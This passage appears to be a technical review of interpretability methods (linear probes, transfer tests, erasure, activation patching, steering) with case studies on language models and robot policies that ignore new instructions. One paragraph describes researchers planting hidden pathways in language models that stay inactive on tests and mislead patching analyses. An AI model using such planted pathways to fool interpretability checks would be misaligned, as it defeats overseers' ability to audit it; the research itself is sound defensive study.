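where d is the distance between the two spreadsheet averages, σ is the spread of the probe's scores within each group, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and a threshold midway between the spreadsheet groups. If d/2σ is 2, the error rates are:

| Alignment α | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
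| Error on spreadsheets | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

Separate probes for Word documents and spreadsheets could both be highly accurate at any of these alignments. Only the transfer test shows whether "only copy" has one shared direction or two unrelated ones.

Some of Marks and Tegmark's probes failed this test. One trained on Llama-2-13B with only "larger than" statements got 7% of "smaller than" statements right. It had probably learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" statements. The probes that transferred well were trained on both a type of statement and its opposite, so this shortcut no longer worked.

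Kutluozen and colleagues tested transfer in DINOv3 by drawing scenes with the same layout in two visual styles. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. In an untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's advantage was therefore about the same across styles (0.42) as within one (0.40), which is good evidence that training produced some shared directions for position. But the scale of the predictions did not transfer, and even after correcting for it, R² was only 0.16 from one style to the other and 0.31 in reverse.

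They also reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the positions. Positions explained 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. A linear probe can therefore be very accurate even when the facts it recovers account for a small part of the network's activity. This result means DINOv3 does not have the strict kind of linear world model that Kutluozen and colleagues define, in which the chosen facts dominate the activations. Position may still be important to DINOv3, since a general-purpose network has many other things to represent.

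Transfer also depends on where the researcher probes. Yang and colleagues proved that common nonlinear functions tend to weaken alignment in simplified networks. When they removed one such function just before the point they were probing in the open-weight model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 concepts tested, each a translation between two languages. Probe accuracy in new contexts rose by about one percentage point on average. The effect is small, but a probe that fails to transfer from one point in a network may do better at another.

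A probe's success in a new context isn't conclusive either, because some cues in the text transfer too. *How High Is 0.6?* trained its text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. The classifier still identified the user's age group 88% of the time, where chance was 25%. The baseline for a probe's transfer score should therefore be the score of a text classifier trained and tested in the same contexts as the probe.

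### When a probe fails

A failed probe does not mean the information is absent, as the Othello probes for black and white discs showed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than linear probes did.

Researchers can make a negative result more convincing by trying other probes. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that a linear probe on DINOv3 did worse at high physical intensities. Two kinds of nonlinear probe also did much worse at high intensities, so the linear probe's simplicity probably didn't cause the drop. But we can attribute the drop to the network only if we also know that the images still contained the missing information.

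A probe can also fail because too few of the examples contain evidence of the property being tested. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) imagine an auditor checking whether a language model encodes gender. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe always gives the female example the higher score. On ordinary text, where about 70% of sentences contain no sign of gender, it ranks a random pair correctly 70% of the time. On a hundred sentences with even fewer signs of gender, it does so 55% of the time.

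The 70% is close to the best possible result. If 30% of sentences have a clear marker, 9% of pairs have a marker in both sentences and 42% have a marker in just one. A perfect probe ranks all these pairs correctly. It can only guess on the remaining 49% and gets half of them right, so its total is 9 + 42 + 24.5 = 75.5%. The model's representation of gender could be equally clear in both tests.

The 55% is too uncertain to interpret. With a hundred test sentences split evenly between the two groups, guessing typically scores within about 6 points of 50%. Hai and Li derive the smallest share of marked sentences that an audit can detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, that share is about 5.1/(s√n), where s measures how far apart the two groups are and n is the number of sentences. With s = 2, an audit of a hundred sentences can detect gender information if at least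 26% of them have markers. With four hundred sentences, the minimum is 13%. Below the threshold, the auditor should report that the test was too weak, not that the model is unbiased.

### What a probing report should contain

Most of these checks are cheap, because they reuse recorded activations or never run the network at all. For a claim that the shared-drive agent represents which files are only copies, a sound report would include:

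- **The exact claim.** The researcher states which fact the probe predicts, from which layer and token, and on what kind of drive. A probe score alone supports only the claim that the information is decodable.
- **Floors and a ceiling.** The researcher chooses the floors in advance, for example file names alone and then names with folders and dates. The ceiling could come from people who try to identify the only copies from the same listing.
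- **Scores with margins of error.** The report gives results for linear and nonlinear probes, and for the same probes trained on random labels.
- **Randomised networks.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on networks with some or all of their weights randomised. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.
- **A transfer test.** The probe trains on one team's drive and runs on the drive of a team with different naming habits. A text classifier makes the same transfer for comparison.
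- **The smallest detectable effect.** If the probe fails, this figure shows whether the sample was large enough for the failure to mean anything.

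## Does the network use the information a probe finds?

Even a probe that passes all these checks cannot show that the network uses the information, so researchers also intervene on the activations. They can erase the information, swap in activations from another run, or push the activations in a chosen direction.

### Erasing

The probe from the shared-drive example has weights w = (2, −1). To erase what it detects, a researcher subtracts from each activation vector h its component along w. The file with h = (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6), and the file with h = (1, 3) becomes (1.4, 2.8). Since w·h is now 0 for both, the probe gives them the same output. Later layers that depend only on h₁ + 2h₂, as in the earlier example, are again unaffected. If they depend on h₁, the first file had the higher value before the erasure and has the lower one after it, so the agent may change how it treats the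 two files.

Networks often encode a fact along many directions, so in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, removed its directions, and trained another probe on the rest. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. They applied the method to BERT, an early language model, just before it predicts each word. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

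| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed word type | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad word type | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
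| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly uses information about word types at the layer tested, since erasing it harms word prediction far more than removing random directions does. Phrase boundaries can also be decoded there, but erasing them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information only in earlier layers. The input in this test included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

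The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT has 768 activations per token, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions does nearly as much harm. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the network and retrained its output step. This fully restored accuracy for broad word types but brought it back to only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

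If erasing information has no effect, the network may still use that information. When researchers erased broad word types from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, because the erasure left nonlinear traces that those layers could use to rebuild the information.

### Patching

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose two shared drives are identical except that one has a second copy of the report in another folder. Following the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher would:

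1. run the agent on the drive without the second copy and save its activations;
2. run it on the drive with the second copy, overwriting the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones;
3. check whether the agent, which was about to delete the report, now spares it.

If patching activations from the run with no copy into the run with a copy makes the agent spare the report, those activations are sufficient to change the decision in this setting. Patching in the other direction tests whether the agent needs them to keep sparing the report. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two components each signal that the report has no copy, and either signal is enough to save it. Patching one of these signals into the run with a copy saves the report, but replacing one in the run with no copy changes nothing, because the other component still signals that there is no copy.

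A successful patch shows that the activations carry some difference between the two inputs that affects the output, but it does not show which difference. If the second drive also has more folders, the agent might be responding to the number of folders.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did to edit Othello boards. Success shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) demonstrated this difference in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public copies from many stages of training. They wrote prompts that gave each of several names a task and ended with a question about one name's task. When the model answered wrongly, they steered it towards the correct answer, towards the answer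 a probe had decoded, or in a random direction of the same size.

| Training step | Errors | Repaired by correct target | Repaired by probe's target | Repaired by random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer repaired 239 errors (80%), while steering towards the probe's target repaired 56. The two are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the errors. When the researchers steered towards the correct answer, they were therefore often supplying an answer that the probe couldn't find in the model. By the end of training, steering towards the probe's target repaired 64% of errors, which is better evidence that the model has usable information. Steering can also turn correct answers into errors. Over all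 trials, steering towards the probe's target slightly reduced accuracy at step 8,000, from 25.5% to 23.8%, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

### Decodable but unused

The clearest test cases are tasks where researchers know exactly which facts matter. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). After ([{, if the next symbol closes a bracket, it must be }, because { is the latest bracket still open, called the "top of the stack". The depth is 3, the number of open brackets, and distance measures how far apart two brackets are in the nesting.

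Probes could decode all three, though not equally well. A probe identified the top bracket every time, while predictions of depth and distance had correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 with the true values. Erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on brackets that close far from where they opened. Erasing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas erasing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the network's attention from the closing position to the top bracket, accuracy fell by 97 points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

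The network may still use depth or distance. The probes worked on activations after the last layer, when the network has already retrieved the top bracket, so erasing information there may come too late. Erasing even the top-bracket direction from these activations had little effect. Removing the probes' directions from the vectors that determine attention reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that depth or distance helps the network find the bracket. However, this result was compared with the earlier edits, not with random directions. In the other test, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the distance directions.

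Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that information can be decodable without affecting the answer, and vice versa, in a 12-layer image model that counts black shapes on a grid. The model has a token for each region of the image and a summary token that produces the answer. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token did not change the answer, partly because the model's design prevents shape tokens from affecting the answer after the last attention step.

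In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied an object's activations from a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image. The model then answered "two", although probes recovered the total poorly from object tokens. These activations seem to carry a rough signal about the total. When the source was a four-object image, copying one object's activations raised the answer from one to two, and no combination they tried raised it to four. A researcher who chose tokens by probe score alone would have picked ones that no longer affected the answer.

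A single probe can also combine information the network uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer falsely. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the gap between the first two groups remained but was much smaller.

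### Wrong answers with the right information inside

For following instructions, the most important cases are those where a model gives the wrong answer although a probe can decode the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple", continued with filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", and after more filler asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler after each key, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. On trials where it chose the wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The probe's accuracy was lower in the other three conditions. It was 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler, and 35.4% and 12.4% on a task that asked for the first of several values.

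Karim and colleagues conclude that the model has the answer but fails to route it to the output. They support this with a test using 1,024 tokens of filler, in which repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But repeating the assignment also puts the answer close to the question, which would help even a model that no longer had the answer.

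*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reported a similar gap on questions about cause and effect. The prompts described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

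Their interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. They compared the model's outputs on pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped. Erasing the main direction shrank the difference by 96%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing the activations along the main direction alone did not reliably change the answers. Copying in the whole activation vector from a similar question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of wrong answers, but this was at layer 27 of 28, so close to the output that it may simply have copied the other question's answer.

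Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly entangled with the format of the questions, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on others. Changing the answer format gives better evidence that the model has the information. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the correct direction in 99% of cases when it chose between two labelled arrows, compared with 26% for an ordinary yes-or-no question, so it can use the information in at least one format.

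Ravulapalli and Chadha object to inferring from such a gap that the information never reached the output. Suppose the agent gives "delete" a score of 0 for every file, and gives "spare" a score of −1 if the file is an only copy and −2 if it has a backup. It always chooses "delete" because 0 is the higher score. A probe on the activations could correctly identify every only copy that the agent wrongly deletes, but so could a probe on the two scores. The information has reached the scores but is too weak to change the choice. Adding 1.5 to every "spare" score would correct the agent's behaviour without changing how it represents the drive.

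One way to test whether a network loses information between its final activations and its scores for the possible answers is to train a decoder on each and compare their accuracy. On 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no advantage for the activations. The decoder trained on activations was right 14% of the time, and the one trained on scores was right 18% of the time. This is a weak test, because each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer and was tested on new wording. In another task, where six models tracked the value of a variable in a Python program, a probe never did better than the models' own scores.

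The objection doesn't solve the practical problem, since the agent still deletes the report, but it does weaken Karim and colleagues' explanation. Their probe shows that the right answer was available near the output, but not whether the network failed to pass it on or gave more weight to something else.

### Can interventions mislead?

An edit may put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. An edit that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found such departures with three common methods, including the one Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs. A departure is harmless if later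 layers do not respond to it, but it may activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how this can produce a false success. In a simplified version, a network has three activations. The first, h₁, is +1 if a file is the only copy and −1 if it has a backup, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. The second, h₂, is always 0. The third, h₃, has the same values as h₁. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, and the network spares the file if the output is positive.

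A researcher now takes a file with a backup, (−1, 0, −1), and patches in the value of the combined direction h₁ + h₂ from an only copy, (1, 0, 1). The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, and the patch splits the increase equally between h₁ and h₂, giving (0, 1, −1). The output is 2×1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a real only copy. The patch changes the output only through h₂, which never varies on real files, and leaves h₃, the activation the network uses, unchanged. To detect this problem, the paper recommends repeating the patch without the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Here that leaves h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer changes the output.

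*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion also covers sensible explanations, and that the illusions observed in practice came from how the researchers trained and tested their edits. Another possible check is to patch the component's whole state, which can't create such a mixture within the component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes an illusory direction that reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component changed it by only 8%. But a direction that the earlier researchers had validated also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, so a mismatch calls for further checks but doesn't prove that the direction is illusory.

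Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. When an algorithm searched for a direction to patch on a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successful patches worked mainly through the more visible kinds of planted pathway. Two standard measures of how unusual the edited activations were did worse than chance at identifying these patches.

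A better method was to limit each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect survived. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the direction that normally carries the answer. Ordinary edits are probably safer than the planted cases suggest, though the method can miss some failures.

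Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly took over its function. Disabling a component can therefore make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the original effect, which usually leaves enough of the effect to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found that the repair was imperfect across many attention heads.

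The remedy is to edit several places at once. Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks to match verbs to their subjects. In three of them, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when they blocked the links in both layers. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, showed that editing components one at a time can miss interactions between them. They then tested two attention heads in GPT-2 small together. Changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, so editing them one at a time would have been fairly reliable in that case.

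### A test for the shared drive

To show that the agent's representation of only copies drives its behaviour, a researcher needs a probe that works on new drives and an edit whose consequences are predictable across different requests. Suppose the edit makes the activations encode a backup for the report, while the drive itself stays the same:

| Request | Before the edit | After the edit, if the agent uses the fact |
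|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary files | Spares the report | Deletes the report |
| Archive every file that has no backup | Archives the report | Skips the report |
| Which files would we lose if this drive failed? | Names the report | Leaves out the report |
| List the files by date | Lists all forty | Lists all forty |

If the direction only encoded "act on this file", editing it could produce the result in the first row but not the second, where the same edit has to make the agent leave the file alone. The edits to Othello boards were convincing for a similar reason, because changing one disc made some moves legal and others illegal. The last row is a check that the edit hasn't disrupted the agent generally.

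The edit should use values from real runs, and its effect should persist when later neurons stay within their natural ranges. Edits of the same size in random directions, and edits to an unrelated fact such as the file's age, should not produce the same pattern. The reverse edit should make the agent protect a piece of junk.

These results would show that the representation can influence the agent's choices. To test whether the agent depends on it, the researcher would also erase the information at every layer and token where it is decodable. If the agent still spares the report on the original drive, it has another way of deciding, such as the rule about Word documents. The researcher could then test for that rule by saving the report as plain text.

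## When a robot ignores its instruction, has it failed to represent it?

It is easy to tell when a robot departs from an instruction, because anyone can see which object its arm picks up. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a sentence such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" and outputs a short series of arm movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict future video of the scene. Both are robot policies, meaning networks that choose a robot's actions. In this section, a world model means a state representation of which visible object the instruction refers to and where it is.

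### Success without instructions

Much of this research uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Policies trained on LIBERO complete most of its tasks, but they can do much of this without an instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs with and without the sentence:

| Policy | Success with instructions | Success without instructions | Without instructions, when all tasks share one scene |
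|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

In most of LIBERO, the objects on the table reveal the task. The last column covers the part where they don't, and where the policies nearly always fail without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without any instructions. That policy succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks from another benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions.

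*APT* (2026) gives a short formal explanation. Let v be the images, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action, and let H(ℓ|v) be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the images. Then

H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action. If every training scene comes with only one task, the right side is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows it. If each scene comes with two equally common tasks, the instruction can provide up to one bit of information about the action. *APT* argues that training favours the policy that ignores the instruction because it is simpler. That is plausible, but the inequality only shows that such a policy can fit the demonstrations nearly as well.

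A test of instruction following therefore has to keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark to do this. Given a new instruction in a familiar scene, π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the scene's original task 60.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the object used in the original task from one set of new tasks, average success across the three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%, so the VLAs were physically able to do some of the tasks they had failed.

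### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of policies that fail in this way. They used ten simulated LIBERO scenes and six real ones, each with six possible targets. In each, they changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. They recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to approach or handle, and whether it completed the task.

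| Setting | Policy | Attempts on new target | Attempts on old target | New task completed | Old task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 (VLA) | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| | FastWAM (WAM) | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA (WAM) | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
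| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The instruction still affected the policies. In the simulated suite with these objects, replacing it with a random sentence cut GR00T N1.7's success at the original task from 98.5% to 52.8%. Replacing only the nouns with random ones, such as "volcano", cut it to 94.4%. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar pattern by patching activations in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The predicted movements changed a lot in response to an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right", but much less in response to the name of an object that wasn't there.

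Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to predict which object the current instruction named. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, both before and after the policies were trained on these tasks. The researchers concluded that the policies still encode the new target but that this information does not control the arm.

The probe result is weaker than it sounds because the probes used the activations of the instruction's own words. A classifier given only the text could also find the word "milk" every time, so the probes could not outperform it. The result shows that the network has not discarded the word, but not that it has connected the word with the carton on the table. Jiang and colleagues also say that their probes do not establish this connection.

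They also measured how much each type of input contributed, through attention, to the robot's movements. Instruction words accounted for 26% to 28% of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin, a simulator with a two-armed robot. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18% to 23%, 13.5% and about 12%, in the same order. Images or the robot's own joint positions contributed more. These low shares are only weak evidence that language has little control over the movements, since a single word can be enough to pick out an object.

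In one example, the researchers changed the target for π0.5 from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm picked up. This example may be unrepresentative, because *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in π0.5 picked out soup and butter when the instruction named them, but showed little preference for BBQ sauce.

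Training on LIBERO also changed how π0.5's activations for the instruction's words were grouped. Beforehand they grouped mainly by the requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, as one would expect if the policy had learned a habit for each scene. Jiang and colleagues made no edits to test this and say that their analyses do not establish a causal mechanism.

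### Finding the target in the picture

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed the image activations instead of the word activations. They compared OpenWAM, a WAM that mostly ignores new instructions, with a copy retrained on demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions. This kind of retraining raised success on new scenes from 11% to 48%.

The network divides its main camera image into 80 patches. For every patch that shows one of the candidate objects, a linear probe predicted whether the instruction asks for that object. The researchers used 515 instructions in 256 scenes, at least two per scene. If a scene contains a red cup and a green cup, the right answer for the red cup's patches is "yes" when the instruction asks for the red cup and "no" when it asks for the green one, although the image is identical. A probe with no information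 about the instruction therefore scores exactly 50%, however well it recognises cups. The researchers left out background patches because always answering "no" would have been right for 91% of all patches.

Averaged over 270 places in the network, probe accuracy was 51.5% in the original OpenWAM and 77.5% in the retrained copy. It reached at least 90% at 91 of those places in the copy and at none in the original. Jiang and colleagues' probes were near-perfect, but they tested a different fact in different models, so the results don't conflict. A policy can preserve the word "red" while its activations for the red cup barely show that this is the cup to pick up.

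Attention to the words that distinguish one request from another fell by about 21% in the retrained copy, so increased attention to the instruction does not explain why retraining worked. In a smaller test with 24 instructions, this attention had no detectable correlation with success. Probe accuracy was a somewhat better predictor. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with roughly triple the odds of success, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 scenes.

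### Training the target to be readable

If policies that follow instructions make the target easy for a linear probe to read, making it readable might produce instruction following. Ji and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They attached a linear readout to three of the network's 30 layers. For each image patch, it predicts which parts belong to the requested object.
2. They gave the network the first image of a scene with different instructions, along with masks that mark the requested object and the alternatives.
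3. They trained the network and the readouts together to make these predictions, while continuing to train on the original demonstrations. They added no demonstrations of the new tasks.
4. They removed the readouts and ran the policy.

OpenWAM's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. It touched the requested object in 90.3% of attempts, up from 14.4%, and completed the old task in 11.4%, down from 80.9%. Its success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%. Two other WAMs also improved on LIBERO-CF, InternW0-Δ from 23.5% to 74.6% and LingBot-VA from 12.3% to 29.8%.

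The method also worked on a real robot facing a red, a green and a blue button. Every demonstration showed the red one being pressed. When the instruction named green or blue, the original OpenWAM failed all ten trials, and the version with the extra training succeeded in all ten.

### A request against a habit

These results are surprising if the rest of the network cannot use the policy's encoding of the target. Ji and colleagues propose instead that the instruction influences the policy, but a habit usually outweighs it. Suppose the robot usually picks up object B in a scene, and A is another object. In their account, the activations for an object's patches are a sum of up to three parts: v for its appearance, P if it is the habitual target, and I if the instruction names it.

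| Instruction names | Activations for A | Activations for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v_A + I | v_B + P | v_A − v_B − P + I |
| B | v_A | v_B + P + I | v_A − v_B − P − I |

Call the two differences in the last column Δ_A and Δ_B. Only the sign of I changes between them, so the instruction component is

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

and everything that stays the same is

U = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2 = v_A − v_B − P

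As a simplified example with a single activation, let v_A = 3, v_B = 2, P = 5 and I = 1, and suppose that later layers choose the object with the higher value. If the instruction names A, the values are 4 for A and 7 for B, so the robot picks up B. If it names B, the values are 3 and 8, and the robot still picks up B. Subtracting B's value from A's gives −3 and −5, so I = 1 and U = −4. The instruction changes the activations in the right direction both times, but not by enough to change the robot's choice.

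Setting v_A = 3, v_B = 7 and P = 0 would give the same four activations. B would then have no habit component, only an appearance that later layers favour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate P from differences in appearance. The method can isolate the instruction's effect, but the "habit" in their account is an interpretation of U.

This also explains why readability and behaviour might improve together. A linear readout with weights w must give A the higher score when the instruction names A, and B the higher score when it names B. That requires w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0, so w·I must exceed |w·U|. In the example, I would have to exceed 4. With I = 5, the values are 8 for A and 7 for B when the instruction names A, so the robot picks up A.

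The researchers looked for this change inside OpenWAM, in scenes the extra training had not covered. They estimated a direction that affects the arm's movements and measured both components along it. Before the extra training, U was −9.5 and I was 2.8, so their sum of −6.7 favoured the habitual object even when the instruction named the other one. Afterwards, U was −5.5 and I was 12.8, so their sum of 7.3 favoured the requested object. The average instruction component had grown about fourfold, and its direction was nearly unchanged (cosine similarity 0.90).

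### Strengthening the request without retraining

Ji and colleagues tested the account causally by editing the original OpenWAM while it ran. In one test, they calculated I for each scene and added 32 times that vector to the requested object's patches. In another, they shifted the patches along U, making the requested object more like a habitual target and the other object less like one.

| Version of OpenWAM | New tasks completed (of 132) | Original tasks completed (of 132) |
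|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 (3.8%) | 132 |
| Instruction component strengthened | 70 (53.0%) | 132 |
| Habit component moved | 67 (50.8%) | 131 |
| Trained to make the target readable | 77 (58.3%) | 131 |

Strengthening the instruction component changed what the robot did, so later layers can use it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a related result for other policies, where copying activations from a run in the same scene with a different instruction could steer the robot towards that instruction's target.

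But the edits to OpenWAM do not show that the unedited network had located the object. Every time the policy planned its next movements, the researchers used the simulator's exact masks to decide which patches to change, so the edit itself supplied the target's location. The edit was also very large. In a typical scene, 32 times the instruction component is almost three times as long as U, whereas the extra training made the component only three to five times its original length. A useful control would add a random vector of the same length to the same patches, since a robot might approach any object whose patches had sufficiently unusual activations.

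### What the extra training leaves open

The training experiment has a related weakness. It changed the network's weights and supplied masks showing which object each instruction referred to, so the network might have learned to locate objects it could not locate before. Its later layers might also have learned to use that information.

Another experiment makes the second possibility unlikely. Ji and colleagues copied the image activations from an early layer of the trained version into the original OpenWAM, left the original's later layers unchanged, and measured how far the first movements went towards the requested object. The copied activations reproduced 98% of the improvement from training in scenes that had masks during training, and 88% in scenes that did not. The original later layers could therefore already turn a clear signal about the target into movement, at least at the start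 of the task.

The role of the earlier layers is harder to settle. The instruction component kept nearly the same direction, which suggests that training strengthened something already present. But 51.5% is barely above chance, so the original signal was either very weak or very hard to separate from differences between objects. When the researchers withheld all masks for some scenes, OpenWAM completed 49.6% of the new tasks in those scenes. That is well above its original success rate on the whole benchmark, but below the 66.9% it achieved in scenes that had masks and different starting positions.

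The experiment also doesn't show that linear readability itself matters. The network learns from the masks which object each name refers to, and this might help with any kind of readout. Training with the same masks and a nonlinear readout would test whether the linear form adds anything.

### Unused or outweighed?

Zhang and colleagues tested the two explanations in π0.5 without giving the policy the target's location. They swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. The arm usually went to where the requested object had been during training.

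An instruction can affect π0.5's movements directly, or it can change the image activations, which then influence the movements. The researchers blocked one route at a time and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object in 200 attempts. They excluded closes that could have come from another habit.

| Version of π0.5 | Closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
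| Direct route blocked | 64 |

If the policy did not use the object's new location, blocking the route through the image should not matter. The fall to zero suggests that the policy does use it, although general damage from the edit might have contributed. Such damage does not explain the rise to 64 well, but the rise fits the view that the direct route was steering the arm toward the object's old location. When the object had not moved, π0.5 still reached it in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not reveal this conflict.

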